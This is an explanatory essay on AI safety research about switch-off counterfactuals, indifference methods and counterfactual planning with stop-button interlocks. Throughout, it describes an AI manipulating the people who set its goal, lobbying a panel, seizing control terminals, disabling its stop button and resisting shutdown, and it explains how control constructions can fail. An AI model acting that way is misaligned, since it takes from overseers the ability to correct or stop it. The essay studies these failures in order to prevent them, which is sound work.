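# Representing a counterfactual switch-off inside an AI's learned world model

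## What a switched-off world is and why a goal would refer to it

A switch-off counterfactual sets an AI's goal by what people would have decided if the AI had been off. The AI actually runs, but its goal comes from the decision people make in a hypothetical world where they left it off. The running AI can't influence those people, so it can't get a better goal by persuading, deceiving or coercing anyone. Nobody can observe that world, so the AI has to compute what happens there from its *world model*, the part of an agent that predicts what will happen, including what follows from each action. The hard case is a *learned* world model, which is produced by training rather than written by a programmer.

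The idea addresses a problem in specifying goals. Designers can seldom write down a goal that covers every case, so they let the system learn part of it from people's ratings, demonstrations or answers to questions. This is fairly harmless if the system finishes learning before it acts. But if it learns while acting, its actions can change people's future answers, and some answers are easier to satisfy than others. An AI told to do what people will decide can then raise its score by influencing them to choose something easier.

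In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) describe a child who will take up whatever career a parent recommends. Banking gives 10 units of reward and medicine gives 1. The child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", so the child picks the career by picking which parent to ask. They call such a learning process *riggable* because what the agent can expect to learn depends on how it acts. In an *uninfluenceable* process, facts about the environment determine the goal, and the agent can only discover them. Requiring only that the probability of each goal stay fixed is too weak. Suppose a coin decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent can first swap the two goals, so that it earns its reward when the other side wins. Each goal still has a probability of one half, but the agent will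 make the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

The same researchers give three versions of an instruction about a paper in an envelope. If the agent is told to maximise the reward that someone wrote there an hour ago, it can only find out what was written. If it is told to maximise the reward that will be there in an hour's time, it can write the paper itself. The third version uses the reward that people would have written there in an hour's time *if they had not turned the agent on*. This reward is uninfluenceable, like the first. The agent can still write its own message, but that gives it no information about what people would have written if it had stayed off. However, this reward can only be calculated, whereas anyone can check the first by opening the envelope.

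Armstrong and colleagues tried the construction in a small grid where an agent can walk to a pile of money (worth 10 to a banker) or a stethoscope (worth 1 to a doctor). The agent loses 0.1 for each step and learns its career from the first parent it meets. They trained the agents with Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error algorithm. When both parents would say "doctor", the ordinary learner avoided them, so its career stayed undecided, and took the money. It valued this plan at 4.9, but the plan was worth −0.1 by the correct goal. A second agent's goal was the career its mother would have named if it had walked straight to her. It went directly to the stethoscope, for 0.9. However, Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the agent knows the causal graph and the relevant probabilities, and their counterfactual was a walk to the mother rather than a switch-off. The experiment supports the logic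 of the construction but leaves open whether an agent could find the right counterfactual in a model it had learned for itself.

### World models that can answer "what if"

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) introduces counterfactual worlds with a dice game. A player throws a green die and a red die and adds the numbers. The world model has a variable for each die and one for the score, with arrows running from the dice to the score. Holtman creates a counterfactual world by editing the model so that the red die has a six on every side, and then computes the score in that world. He gives the probability that the counterfactual score is higher than the real one as 5/6, which is correct only if the green die lands the same way in both worlds. If the green die were thrown again, the probability would be about 0.74. This kind of counterfactual therefore changes one part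 of the world and keeps the real outcome of any chance event that the change doesn't affect.

A *structural causal model* makes this exact. It is a set of variables, each computed from its direct causes and an independent random input:

X = f(direct causes of X, U_X)

The random input U_X stands for everything else that affects X. The model can be drawn as a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* traces the approach to the biologist Sewall Wright in the 1920s, and Judea Pearl's book *Causality* is now the standard work on it.

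A small example with three variables is enough for most of what follows. An AI system may have a fault, F. Operators decide whether to start the system, which sets the switch, S, to on or off. A panel then issues a verdict, V, of "cautious" or "permissive" on how the system should behave.

| | Fault | No fault |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Operators leave the AI off | 0.9 | 0.02 |
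| With the AI off, the panel's verdict is "cautious" | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Arrows run from F to S and from F to V because a fault worries both the operators and the panel. A third arrow runs from S to V because an AI that is on can talk to the panel. The table gives the panel's behaviour only when the AI is off, which is the case that matters for the goal.

There are two ways to suppose that the AI is off. *Conditioning* on S = off restricts attention to the cases in which the switch is off and leaves every arrow in place. Operators mostly leave the AI off because something is wrong with it, so faults are more common in these cases and the panel is worried. An *intervention*, written do(S = off), sets the switch directly and cuts the arrow into it from F, so the operators' reasons no longer affect it. The switch's position then gives no evidence about faults, which remain as common as they were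 before. Choosing one method over the other can change the panel's verdict, and therefore the goal.

By the time an AI works out its goal, it is already running and has observed at least that the operators started it. Using such evidence requires a third kind of calculation, which the machine-learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) defines in three steps.

1. *Abduction.* Infer the random inputs from the evidence. In the example, the AI finds itself on. Operators who had seen a fault would probably have left it off, so a fault is now less likely than 0.1.
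2. *Action.* Perform the intervention do(S = off), leaving all the other mechanisms as they were.
3. *Prediction.* Recompute what follows, using the random inputs as inferred from the evidence. The result is a probability for each verdict in the *switched-off world*, and V_off denotes the verdict there.

Each step has its own job. *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) notes that the procedure without the action step reduces to ordinary conditioning, and without the abduction step to a plain intervention. Between the real world and the counterfactual one the random inputs stay the same and a causal law changes; *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) describes the change as an external action that enforces the condition while disturbing the mechanisms as little as possible. (That work also develops a rival reading, in which the laws stay put and the past differs.)

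A learned model will produce a plausible answer without abduction, so the step is easy to skip. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) examines models that generate video of traffic. Suppose someone has a recording of a drive and wants to know what would have happened if the car had taken a different action. In direct prediction, the model receives the opening of the recording and the new action, and generates traffic consistent with both. Finding the true counterfactual also requires using the rest of the recording to work out what the other drivers were doing, then replaying that traffic with the new action. The two results can differ whenever the rest of the recording contains information that the opening did not.

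Even a perfect fit to the data can leave the counterfactual undetermined. Suppose the AI has heard the panel's verdict with the AI on, and wants to infer what the same panel would have said with the AI off. The answer depends on how the panel's random input U_V enters the mechanism, that is, on whether a member who feels lenient today would also have felt lenient with the AI off. Two models can give the same probabilities for everything in the table and for the result of every possible experiment, and still give different answers to this question. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* notes that, in general, counterfactual answers depend strongly on how the noise enters the model.

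### The goal as a formula

With these pieces the goal takes one line. The AI should choose the action a that maximises

E[ u_{V_off}(W_a) | e ]

- e is the evidence: everything the AI has observed so far, including that it is on.
- W_a is the actual outcome of action a, in the real world, with the AI running.
- V_off is the verdict that the panel would have reached in the switched-off world.
- u_v is the utility function that verdict v selects. The designers settle in advance which utility function goes with "cautious" and which with "permissive", or they let the verdict spell the function out, as in Paul Christiano's "indirect normativity", where a person's hypothetical deliberation defines the goal.
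- E[ … | e ] is the average over everything the AI is unsure about, weighted by its probability given e.

For the two verdicts of the example, the average splits in two:

P(V_off = cautious | e) × E[ u_cautious(W_a) | e, V_off = cautious ]
\+ P(V_off = permissive | e) × E[ u_permissive(W_a) | e, V_off = permissive ]

The safety argument is that the action a appears in the expected utilities but not in the probabilities that weight them. New evidence can change these probabilities, and the AI may have good reason to look for it. But the AI expects its probabilities after looking to equal, on average, its current ones, so it cannot plan to shift them in a particular direction.

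The AI also cannot just pick the most likely verdict and act as if it were certain. A fault makes a cautious verdict more likely and may also change what an action does in the real world, so V_off and W_a are correlated and the AI has to use their joint distribution. The scales of the utility functions also matter. If the designers multiplied every value of u_permissive by a hundred, the AI would behave permissively even if there were only a small chance that the panel would have wanted it to.

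In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) describe nearly the same goal, which they call "counterfactual RF", for reward function. Their agent scores the states that actually occur with the reward function that would have been in place if it had followed some fixed, harmless policy. The simplest such policy is to leave the AI off. They argue that an agent can learn to estimate the counterfactual reward function if stable and learnable causal mechanisms produce it, and if those mechanisms work the same way in both worlds. These conditions are hard to meet when the mechanism is a group of people making up their minds.

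The formula also assumes that "S" and "V" refer to the right things. A textbook example defines each letter, but in a learned model somebody has to find the variables that represent the switch, the panel and the panel's verdict. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge a version of this difficulty at the end of their paper, where they note that if the goal comes from asking a parent, someone must define "asking" and "parent". They leave that task outside the paper's scope.

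### Indifference methods

The switched-off world grew out of *indifference methods*. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, began with a person in a room who has a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the slightest hint of defection. The detonator achieves little by itself, because it gives the AI a reason to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong suggested making the AI indifferent to the explosion. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, extended the idea from destruction to learning. An agent that pursues its present values while it waits for people to give it new ones has a motive to interfere with their choice.

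Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, brought the techniques together and sorted them by aim. One aim is a reward that depends on an event without giving the agent any motive to manipulate the event. Another is "effective disbelief", where an agent behaves as if some event could never happen. A third is a smooth change from one reward function to another, with extra rewards that cancel whatever the agent could gain or lose by anticipating the change. All these methods are appealing because they use fairly simple manipulations of the reward, and they work even where nobody fully understands the reward.

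Their running example is a robot at a concert. At the door it is supposed to give wristbands to guests who are old enough to drink, and later, at the bar, it earns a reward for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband. Humans check only one guest in a hundred. An honest robot, which gives wristbands to guests who look old enough, has an expected reward of about 0.50 per guest. Giving everyone a wristband raises this to 0.99, so the reward-maximising robot does that. The remedy is to replace the event "this guest has a wristband" with "this guest would have a wristband if the robot had always checked ID". The robot evaluates this counterfactual by inferring the initial state from what it has seen and rerunning the default policy from there, which is abduction, action and prediction in another notation. It then serves only guests whom it believes to be adults. The counterfactual works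 so well here because an ID check always reveals the guest's age, which was a fact before the robot acted, whereas a panel's verdict on how an AI should behave is not already there to be revealed.

In 2020, Holtman proposed a balancing term in the reward that cancels the expected effect of a goal update. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) offers a construction for arbitrary goals and claims that it works even when the agent knows about the construction. The target behavior has also changed. The philosopher Elliott Thornley's version of the shutdown problem asks for an agent that neither prevents nor causes the pressing of its shutdown button, which is how an indifferent agent should behave. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the ban on causing shutdown, arguing that an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe may do well to encourage its own shutdown, which a purely indifferent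 agent would have no reason to do.

### Reading a verdict and planning in an altered model

The literature uses "counterfactual" for two constructions that are easy to confuse because in both, an agent changes the switch in its own world model.

The goal formula above uses the altered model only to predict what the panel would have said, and that prediction selects the utility function. For everything else, the agent uses the unaltered model, in which it is on and people react to what it does, and predicts the outcomes of its actions as accurately as it can. We call this *reading the verdict*.

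*Planning in an altered model* leaves the utility function unchanged but has the agent plan with false predictions. Holtman has the agent find the action that does best in a counterfactual model and then perform that action in the real world. If the model treats the signal from a control terminal as having no effect on future rewards, the agent expects to gain nothing by seizing the terminal. The post *two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* describes a related agent, which plans as if someone had set a button by intervention, as in do(S = off). In symbols, planning in an altered model puts the counterfactual into W_a, whereas reading the verdict puts it into the subscript of u.

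Everitt and colleagues similarly distinguish changing an agent's utility function from changing its "outcome principle", the rule by which it predicts what its choices will lead to. An observer cannot always tell the two kinds of change apart from the agent's behavior. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that an agent which treats an event as impossible behaves just like one whose reward is constant whenever the event occurs, provided the agent cannot affect the event's probability. Holtman likewise reports that one of his planning agents behaves identically to the agent he had built earlier with a balancing term.

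Reading the verdict, however, prevents both the AI and the actual panel from influencing the goal. Armstrong and O'Rourke say that this sort of counterfactual is no use to people who want control over the agent in the actual world, and Everitt and colleagues warn that such an agent may ignore a real correction that nobody would have made in the counterfactual world. Planning in an altered model is instead meant to let people keep a working control while removing the agent's motive to seize it. The drawback is that the agent acts on predictions its designers know to be false.

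Reading the verdict from the switched-off world also doesn't remove every reason to manipulate people. Suppose the AI in the example concludes that V_off is "permissive". It gains nothing by lobbying the panel, because the panel's real verdict no longer counts. But the operators can still turn it off, and it accurately predicts how much that would reduce its utility. Unless the permissive utility function itself gives weight to the operators' decision, the AI has an ordinary reason to stop them.

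## Choosing the counterfactual: interventions, conditioning and chance events

"Suppose the AI had been off" can mean several things. In the fault example, the probability of a fault differs between conditioning, a plain intervention and the three-step counterfactual, and the chance of a cautious verdict changes with it.

### The fault example worked three ways

Operators leave a faulty system off in 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 of all cases and a sound one off in 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018. The AI is therefore off in 0.108 of cases, and conditioning on its being off raises the probability of a fault from 10% to 83% (0.09/0.108).

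P(V = cautious | S = off) = 0.833 × 0.8 + 0.167 × 0.3 = 0.72

Under the intervention do(S = off), a fault keeps its original probability of 0.1.

P(V = cautious | do(S = off)) = 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.35

The full counterfactual starts from the fact that the operators turned the AI on. They start a faulty system with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and a sound one with probability 0.9 × 0.98 = 0.882, so the probability of a fault, given that the AI is on, is 0.01/0.892 ≈ 0.011. The AI keeps this probability when it models the world in which it is switched off.

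P(V_off = cautious | S = on) = 0.011 × 0.8 + 0.989 × 0.3 = 0.31

The intervention's 0.35 is a weighted average over launches that went ahead and launches that didn't (0.892 × 0.31 + 0.108 × 0.72). It is the right figure for a designer who doesn't yet know what the operators will decide. An AI that is already running knows that its launch went ahead, and 0.31 takes that into account.

A gap of four percentage points can change what the AI does. Suppose some action is worth 1 under the permissive utility function and −2 under the cautious one, with or without a fault, and that doing nothing is worth 0 under both. If p is the probability of a cautious verdict, the action has an expected value of (1 − p) − 2p = 1 − 3p. That is about 0.08 under the full counterfactual, −0.05 under the intervention and −1.15 under conditioning, so the AI takes the action only under the full counterfactual.

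The aim of preventing manipulation doesn't settle which number to use, because the AI's later actions can't change any of them. The numbers differ in whose verdict the AI follows. Under conditioning, it defers to a panel that is usually looking at a broken machine, which is strange when the actual machine probably works. The full counterfactual comes closest to the original idea, since it takes the panel as it actually is and removes only the AI's influence. But it relies on the model's estimate of how well operators spot faults. If they are really no better than chance, their decision to start the AI is no evidence about faults, and the answer should be 0.35. The plain intervention doesn't use that estimate, so an error in the estimate doesn't affect it.

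### Letting a random device decide

An alternative is to use hardware that gives the AI a real chance of staying switched off. Armstrong (2015), in *Un-manipulable counterfactuals*, proposed making the outcome of interest depend on a random event that the AI cannot manipulate. The counterfactual is then the other outcome of that event. His candidates include a chaotic process and the result of a past chaotic process that has been recorded but not yet revealed. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, gave a concrete version in which the signal that starts the AI travels along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. They wanted a baseline for measuring how much an AI had changed the world, but the same setup could be used to define a goal.

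The device, a *chance breaker* (C), occasionally keeps the AI from starting, for reasons unrelated to anything else. The AI learns nothing about faults from the fact that it fired, so conditioning on C = fired leaves the probability of a fault at 0.1 and gives 0.35, the same as do(S = off). Stern (2016), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs*, explains that one can treat an intervention as an extra cause, outside the graph, that fixes a variable's value and is independent of the variable's usual causes. Conditioning on such a cause doesn't change the probabilities of those usual causes. The two results match because a chance breaker is a physical cause of this kind.

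The AI has to condition on the breaker having fired, not just on being off. If the breaker fires once in a thousand launches, nearly all the cases in which the AI is off are still caused by the operators, and conditioning on S = off gives 0.71, only slightly less than before. The designers can also place the breaker after the start button and have the AI condition on both the operators pressing start and the breaker blocking the signal. The probability of a fault is then 0.011, and the result is 0.31. This way, ordinary conditioning can reproduce the full counterfactual.

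The main advantage is that conditioning needs only probabilities, whereas an intervention also needs a graph whose arrows point the right way. The switch-off also sometimes actually happens, so over many launches people could compare the AI's predictions with what panels decided when the breaker fired, much as a randomised trial shows what happens to patients who don't get the drug. This check isn't possible for an edit that exists only inside a model.

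A breaker can be unpredictable and outside the AI's control without being independent of faults. Suppose it is a relay in the same machine, and it fires in 0.2% of launches with a fault and 0.1% of launches without one. When the relay fires, the probability of a fault is 0.18, and the chance of a cautious verdict rises from 0.35 to 0.39. The panel must also respond only to the AI being off. If a blown relay makes the panel nervous about the laboratory's equipment, the breaker affects the verdict by a second route, and the calculation is wrong even if the relay is perfectly random.

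### What a rare event costs

Designers will want the breaker to fire rarely, because they lose a launch each time it does. In principle they can make it as rare as they like, since a conditional probability doesn't depend on how likely the condition is. In a comment on Armstrong's post, Paul Christiano gave two reasons for caution.

One problem concerns the AI's beliefs. When something very improbable happens, far-fetched explanations become relatively likely. Suppose the breaker fires by chance once in a million launches, and the AI thinks there is a one in 100,000 chance that a saboteur has rigged it to fire. If the AI then supposes that the breaker fired, sabotage is ten times as likely as chance, so the AI predicts the verdict of a panel in a sabotaged laboratory. If the breaker fired by chance once in a hundred launches, sabotage would account for only about one firing in a thousand.

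Christiano's other reason is that the goal would depend on how people behave in a situation they have almost certainly never met. He expected that if a button with a tiny failure rate failed, they would probably panic. The post *humans get different counterfactuals* suggests that people might decide all their models of the world are wrong, or might ignore the failure and turn the AI on anyway. Its remedy is a breaker with two stages. The start signal has a 1% chance of being stopped at the first stage and a tiny chance of being stopped at the second, and people can't tell which stage stopped it. The AI conditions on the second stage stopping the signal. If that stage blocks one signal in a million, people who find the AI off will be about 99.99% sure that the first stage was responsible. A one-in-a-hundred failure is common enough for them to have planned for it, and they could commit in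 advance to leaving the AI off.

This helps with the people but not with the AI's beliefs, because the AI still conditions on a one-in-a-million event. A simpler design seems better for reading a verdict. A laboratory that can tolerate losing one launch in a hundred could drop the second stage and have the AI condition on the first.

Conditioning has a further limit when the AI's model predicts data. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out that people can condition such a model on observations but not on facts about the world, unless they can access the model's knowledge. If a designer supplied a log entry reading "breaker fired", the model would predict what tends to follow such entries, including forged ones.

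### An AI that watches itself run

An AI that is working out its goal has a lot of evidence that it is on, including camera images, records of its own calculations and perhaps a transcript of this morning's meeting with the panel. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a non-agentic AI that answers questions about the world, including questions that assume its answer will have no influence, for instance because someone deletes the answer at once. However, if the assumption flatly contradicts the AI's data, the conditional probability is undefined and any answer could count as correct.

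If the contradiction falls just short of certainty, the AI does get an answer, but often a bizarre one. Armstrong's post *Which counterfactuals should an AI follow?* illustrates this with a juror at the trial of RM, who is accused of killing Tybalt C. A journalist who is testifying blurts out that RM took part in a street brawl with the Capulet gang. The judge tells the jury to act as if the journalist had not said this. The juror could follow this instruction in four ways.

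On the *causal* reading, the juror sets "RM was in the brawl" to false and cuts the arrows leading into it. But the juror still remembers what the journalist and the judge said, and needs to explain their remarks. Perhaps a conspiracy pressured them both. A conspiracy to frame RM suggests that he is innocent, so the juror acquits him, which the judge did not intend.

The *evidential* reading is ordinary conditioning. It cuts no arrows, so the juror has to explain the causes of the brawl as well as its effects. If RM has the Montague gang's tattoo, and every gang member was in the brawl, the juror may have to imagine a mad tattooist who marks people in their sleep.

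On the *closest world* reading, the juror may set aside some observations. A trial in which nobody mentioned a brawl and RM had no tattoo did not happen, but it would be ordinary, and the juror can reason about it sensibly. This reading requires some measure of how far apart two worlds are.

The *closest model* reading is for people who know too much to suppose the counterfactual easily. If the juror is an old friend of RM who watched him plan the brawl and saw it happen, no nearby world lacks the brawl. The post compares this juror to a palaeontologist asked to suppose that the dinosaurs died out 55 million years ago. Most people can suppose this easily, but it contradicts what the palaeontologist has learned over a whole career. The remedy is to reason as a less informed person would, in this case a juror who has never met the accused.

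The strange explanations all arise because the reasoner changes a variable but keeps the observations that depend on it. Something else then has to account for those observations, and the only candidates left were previously too unlikely to consider. These candidates have consequences of their own. An AI that assumes it is off while keeping its camera images might conclude that somebody is forging its data or secretly running a copy of it. It would then predict what the panel would decide in a laboratory where such things happen.

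Armstrong and Levinstein met this problem in a design with two AIs, Alice and Bob, that must aim a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth. Alice supplies one coordinate and Bob the other. Each AI cares only about worlds in which the other is off, so each gives its coordinate without planning any larger effect on the world. This works as long as they can't see each other. If they are mobile robots, each will notice that the other is active and will have to invent complicated explanations for what it sees. Armstrong and Levinstein conclude that the robots' behaviour is likely to become undefined.

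The three-step counterfactual avoids most of this because the AI uses its observations before it changes the switch. It then recomputes everything downstream of the switch, including its own records, so in the switched-off world the cameras recorded nothing and there is nothing to explain. In symbols, the AI should compute

P(V_off = cautious | e)

and should avoid

P(V = cautious | do(S = off), e),

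which treats the evidence as something observed in the switched-off world. On paper the expressions look much alike, and a programmer could easily implement the wrong one.

The closest-model reading also has a natural counterpart for an AI. Designers could freeze a copy of the world model just before launch and use it to predict what the panel would decide if the AI stayed off. The copy has no memories of running. It also lacks the information that the operators went ahead, so in the fault example it would give 0.35 instead of 0.31. A commenter on the juror post suggested a similar approach, using a subagent that receives only a list of permitted observations. Somebody must draw up that list, and the post concludes that the right model depends on the purpose of the question. In the juror example, the judge wants a fair trial, and that purpose determines what the juror should ignore.

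### Miracles and different pasts

Even the three-step method gives an odd result, because it keeps everything upstream of the switch as it was. In the switched-off world, the operators still checked the system, approved it and pressed the button, but nothing happened. Philosophers have long argued over whether counterfactuals should work like this. If the laws of nature and the earlier state of the world together determine everything, a different switch position requires either a break in the laws or a different past.

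David Lewis held that a counterfactual is about the worlds most similar to ours in which its condition holds. These worlds match the real past until a "small miracle", a break in the laws of nature, brings the condition about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) explains why he had to define "similar" carefully. Suppose President Nixon had a button that would start a nuclear war, and he never pressed it. It seems true that if he had pressed it, there would have been a war. Yet a world in which he pressed it and a short circuit stopped the missiles looks far more like ours than one with a war. In 1979 Lewis replied by ranking the criteria for similarity. Avoiding large miracles matters most, then matching the facts exactly over as much of history as possible, then avoiding small miracles. Approximate resemblance counts for little or nothing.

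An AI's designers would face the same problem if they defined the switched-off world as the "closest" one. Suppose the running AI has talked the panel into a permissive verdict. If closeness means general resemblance, a switched-off world in which the panel also happens to reach a permissive verdict will count as closer. The manipulated verdict would then become part of the goal, which the construction is supposed to prevent. Any measure of closeness therefore has to ignore resemblance in whatever the AI could have affected.

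Pearl prefers structural models to Lewis's possible worlds. In a structural model, the miracle becomes an edit to one equation, and the graph determines what else changes. This suits a machine better because it can look up which equation to replace, whereas with Lewis's ranking it would have to judge how large a miracle is. Stern reports a related complaint from the philosopher James Woodward, who finds Lewis's criteria too unclear to give definite answers and sees no reason why people should use them.

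The alternative is *backtracking*, which keeps the laws and changes the past. In an example the encyclopedia borrows from Frank Jackson, a thrill-seeking friend who doesn't want to die is sitting on the edge of a high roof. If the friend jumped, the fall would be fatal. But one can also say that if the friend had jumped, there would have been a net, because this friend would never jump without one. Both claims sound reasonable, but the first keeps the real past, in which there is no net, while the second backtracks to what would have led the friend to jump.

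Dorr, in *Against Counterfactual Miracles*, considers a person who might have blinked at a certain moment but didn't. The blink seems to require either a broken law of nature or a different past, and Dorr accepts the different past. *Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking* seeks an account that requires neither. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* treats counterfactuals that change the past and those that hold it fixed as suited to different purposes, and cites psychological experiments in which people switch between them depending on the context. A plain-English instruction about what people would have decided "if the AI had been off" therefore doesn't specify which kind the AI should use.

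The same work shows how backtracking can be computed, and why its answers are less definite. In its example, X is a random input, Y is X plus a second input, and Z is X plus Y plus a third. The observed values are X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2, so the three inputs must be 1, 1 and −1. The question is what Z would have been if Y had been 3. An intervention overwrites Y and leaves X alone, which gives Z = 3. Backtracking traces the change in Y to a change in the inputs. If only the second input was larger, Z is again 3. If only X was larger, Z is 4, and if they share the change equally, Z is 3.5. Choosing among these requires a probability distribution over the alternative inputs given the real ones. *A New Approach to Backtracking Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) describes this distribution as controlling how closely the alternative inputs resemble the originals.

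In the fault example, this distribution would determine much of the AI's goal. The chance of a cautious verdict would be 0.8 if the AI supposed that the operators left it off because of a fault, and 0.31 if it supposed they did so for an unrelated reason. Mixtures of the two explanations give anything in between, and the designers would have to choose the mixture.

A backtracking change can also alter things that have no causal connection with the condition. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) uses the standard example of Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and breaks it. Suppose the closest world in which Billy doesn't throw is one in which neither of them does. The bottle then survives, so Billy's throw counts as a cause of the breakage although his rock never touched the bottle. Similarly, the closest world in which an AI is off might be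 one where its laboratory lost its funding, and the panel would be deciding about something else.

One advantage of backtracking is that people in the counterfactual world know why the AI is off, whereas under an intervention they find that it inexplicably won't start. Intervention is still the better choice for reading a verdict, because the purpose is to remove the AI's influence on the panel, and backtracking also changes the circumstances the panel is judging. The operators' confusion remains a problem, and how serious it is depends on when the AI is switched off and for how long.

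### When, for how long, and off in what sense

The small graph has a single switch, but a real AI has a switch position at every moment, and a specification has to define which of them to change. Suppose the AI starts on Monday, the panel votes on Friday, and the intervention turns the AI off from Wednesday. The switched-off world still contains everything the AI said to the panel on Monday and Tuesday, so an AI that knew this would have an incentive to lobby on those two days. The intervention therefore has to come before the AI's first chance to affect the panel, which may be earlier than the official launch if panel members saw the AI in testing.

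Going back further makes the AI recompute more history, and each step adds error. Philosophers also have trouble fixing a starting point. Some analyse a counterfactual by the chances shortly before it was settled that its condition was false, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that nobody has said what "shortly before" means. Choosing the time when the condition was most likely could mean going back a long way. Fernandes, in *The Branchpoint Proposal and the Role of Counterfactuals*, reasons from a hypothetical scenario in which the condition is "maximally unsettled". For an AI launch, that might be a meeting weeks earlier at which the operators were evenly split on whether to launch. The last moment before the AI could affect anyone seems a better choice here, because it removes all of the AI's influence and as little else as possible.

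The intervention has to hold the switch off at every step until the panel has reached its verdict. Armstrong and Levinstein note that if the start signal fails, people will probably try again. If the intervention holds the switch off only for the first moment, the operators in the imagined world restart the AI, and it then talks to the panel. Because the restarted AI runs the same program as the real one, a program that lobbies panels would get a more convenient V_off than one that doesn't, and the AI would again have a motive to manipulate.

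But the longer the switch stays off, the stranger the imagined world becomes. Operators who press a working button forty times without result will call in engineers, and the panel will hear about it. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest keeping the AI in a sealed box, mainly so that people can't see whether it is active. A panel that can't tell whether the AI is on won't notice a failed launch. This works only if the AI has little to do with people before the verdict. Otherwise, a shorter interval between launch and verdict gives the two worlds less time to diverge.

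"Off" could also mean that people stopped the AI, built it but never started it, or never built it. If they stopped it, they had a reason, and the panel will want to know what it was. If they never built it, there may be no panel, since there would be no AI for it to make decisions about. If they built it but never started it, which is Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline, the panel still exists and has a reason to decide how the AI should behave.

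The specification also has to say which other systems are switched off along with the AI. Copies of the AI, successors it might have helped to build, and another laboratory's AI could all influence the panel just as the original could. *Conditioning Predictive Models* considers how to get predictions of a future without other powerful AIs, for example by conditioning on a disaster that destroys chip factories or on an all-out nuclear war. Such conditions might work for getting research from a predictive model, but a panel of war survivors would be a poor guide to what people want from an AI today. An intervention can switch off other systems without a war, provided the model represents them separately and the designers list them. With chance breakers, the laboratories would have to share one device, because if each has its own, then whenever one AI's breaker fires, the other AI is almost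 certainly still running and can talk to the panel.

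## Counterfactual planning: one model for learning, another for choosing actions

Designers who have decided what "off" means still have to build the counterfactual into a machine that keeps learning while it acts. Holtman describes such machines with two diagrams. One shows the *learning world*, in which the agent acts and collects data. The other shows the *planning world*, a model inside the agent's computer that it uses to choose actions. The designers can alter the planning world while the agent keeps learning about the real world as accurately as it can.

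### From observations to an action

At each time step, the environment is in a state x and the agent takes an action a. The environment then moves to a new state x′ with a probability that depends on its true dynamics, T. (Holtman writes the dynamics as S, but here S stands for the switch.) The agent repeats five steps.

1. *Record.* It adds the triple (x′, x, a) to its *observational record*, o, a list of everything it has seen. The list may start empty, or it may include earlier training runs, for instance in a simulator.
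2. *Learn.* A *learning function* turns the record into a predictor, L. Given a state and an action, L returns the probability of each possible next state. It is the agent's approximation of T.
3. *Build.* The agent constructs a planning world that starts from the current state and uses L to step forward in time. A reward function R, which the designers supply, scores each step.
4. *Plan.* The agent looks for the policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state, with the highest expected total reward, E[R_0 + γR_1 + γ²R_2 + …]. The discount factor γ, which is at most 1, sets how much later rewards count.
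5. *Act.* In the learning world, the agent performs the action that this policy prescribes for the current state. It then records the result and builds a fresh planning world.

An agent that does this with no alterations is a *factual planning agent*. Its planning world is the best projection of the real future that its learning allows, and it is the baseline for the other designs. A counterfactual planner differs from it in the third step. In the simplest example, the planning world ends after N time steps, although the agent will go on acting indefinitely. A plan that brings benefits only after step N has no value in that world, so the agent never tries to build capabilities for the distant future. Its predictor may be able to predict step N + 1 well, but the planner doesn't use that prediction.

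Holtman calls a learning system *perfect* if L eventually equals T, and *reasonable* if L eventually gets close enough to T, which might mean reaching a minimum score on some benchmark. Neither definition involves reward. People more often judge an agent's intelligence by how much reward it collects, and by that standard an agent that lets people switch it off looks like a poor learner. Under Holtman's definitions, the same agent can be a perfect learner that predicts its stop button correctly but leaves the button out of its plans.

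### A stop button that the planner leaves out

The *safety interlock agent* has two operating modes in its learning world, "go" and "stop". In "go" mode it performs whatever action its planning world recommends, and in "stop" mode it performs a null action, which does nothing, at every step. A more elaborate version could follow a prepared shutdown routine instead. Any of three conditions puts the agent into "stop" mode permanently.

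- Someone has pressed the stop button.
- The agent has run for longer than a fixed time, T_max. This covers the case where the people overseeing it can no longer act.
- The expected total reward in the planning world, U, is above a limit, U_max. Holtman treats U as a measure of the agent's power, following Bertrand Russell's view of power as the ability to achieve one's goals. The limit should stop an agent whose power is growing too fast for people to react.

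The planning world is the same one that the factual planning agent uses. It is counterfactual here only because the real agent now has an operating mode, which the planning world's diagram leaves out. People in the planning world can still press the button, and the planner can predict this, but pressing it there doesn't affect the planner's ability to act.

Suppose, for example, that an agent has four steps left, can make 10 paperclips in each, and doesn't discount. People will press the button after the first step with probability ½, unless the agent spends that step disabling it. A factual planner that includes the operating mode in its model expects 10 + ½ × 30 = 25 paperclips if it simply works and 30 if it disables the button first, so it disables the button. The interlock agent expects 40 paperclips from working and 30 from disabling the button, so it works. On average it will make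 only 25, but this overestimate keeps it from interfering.

Holtman distinguishes the agent in the learning world from the agent in the planning world to answer the objection that a sufficiently intelligent agent would remove the interlocks because they reduce its reward. Only the planning-world agent maximises R, and in its world the interlocks do not reduce its reward. The real agent just carries out the planning-world agent's choices. It can even count as perfectly rational if it is given a reward function that equals 1 whenever it does what its program prescribes.

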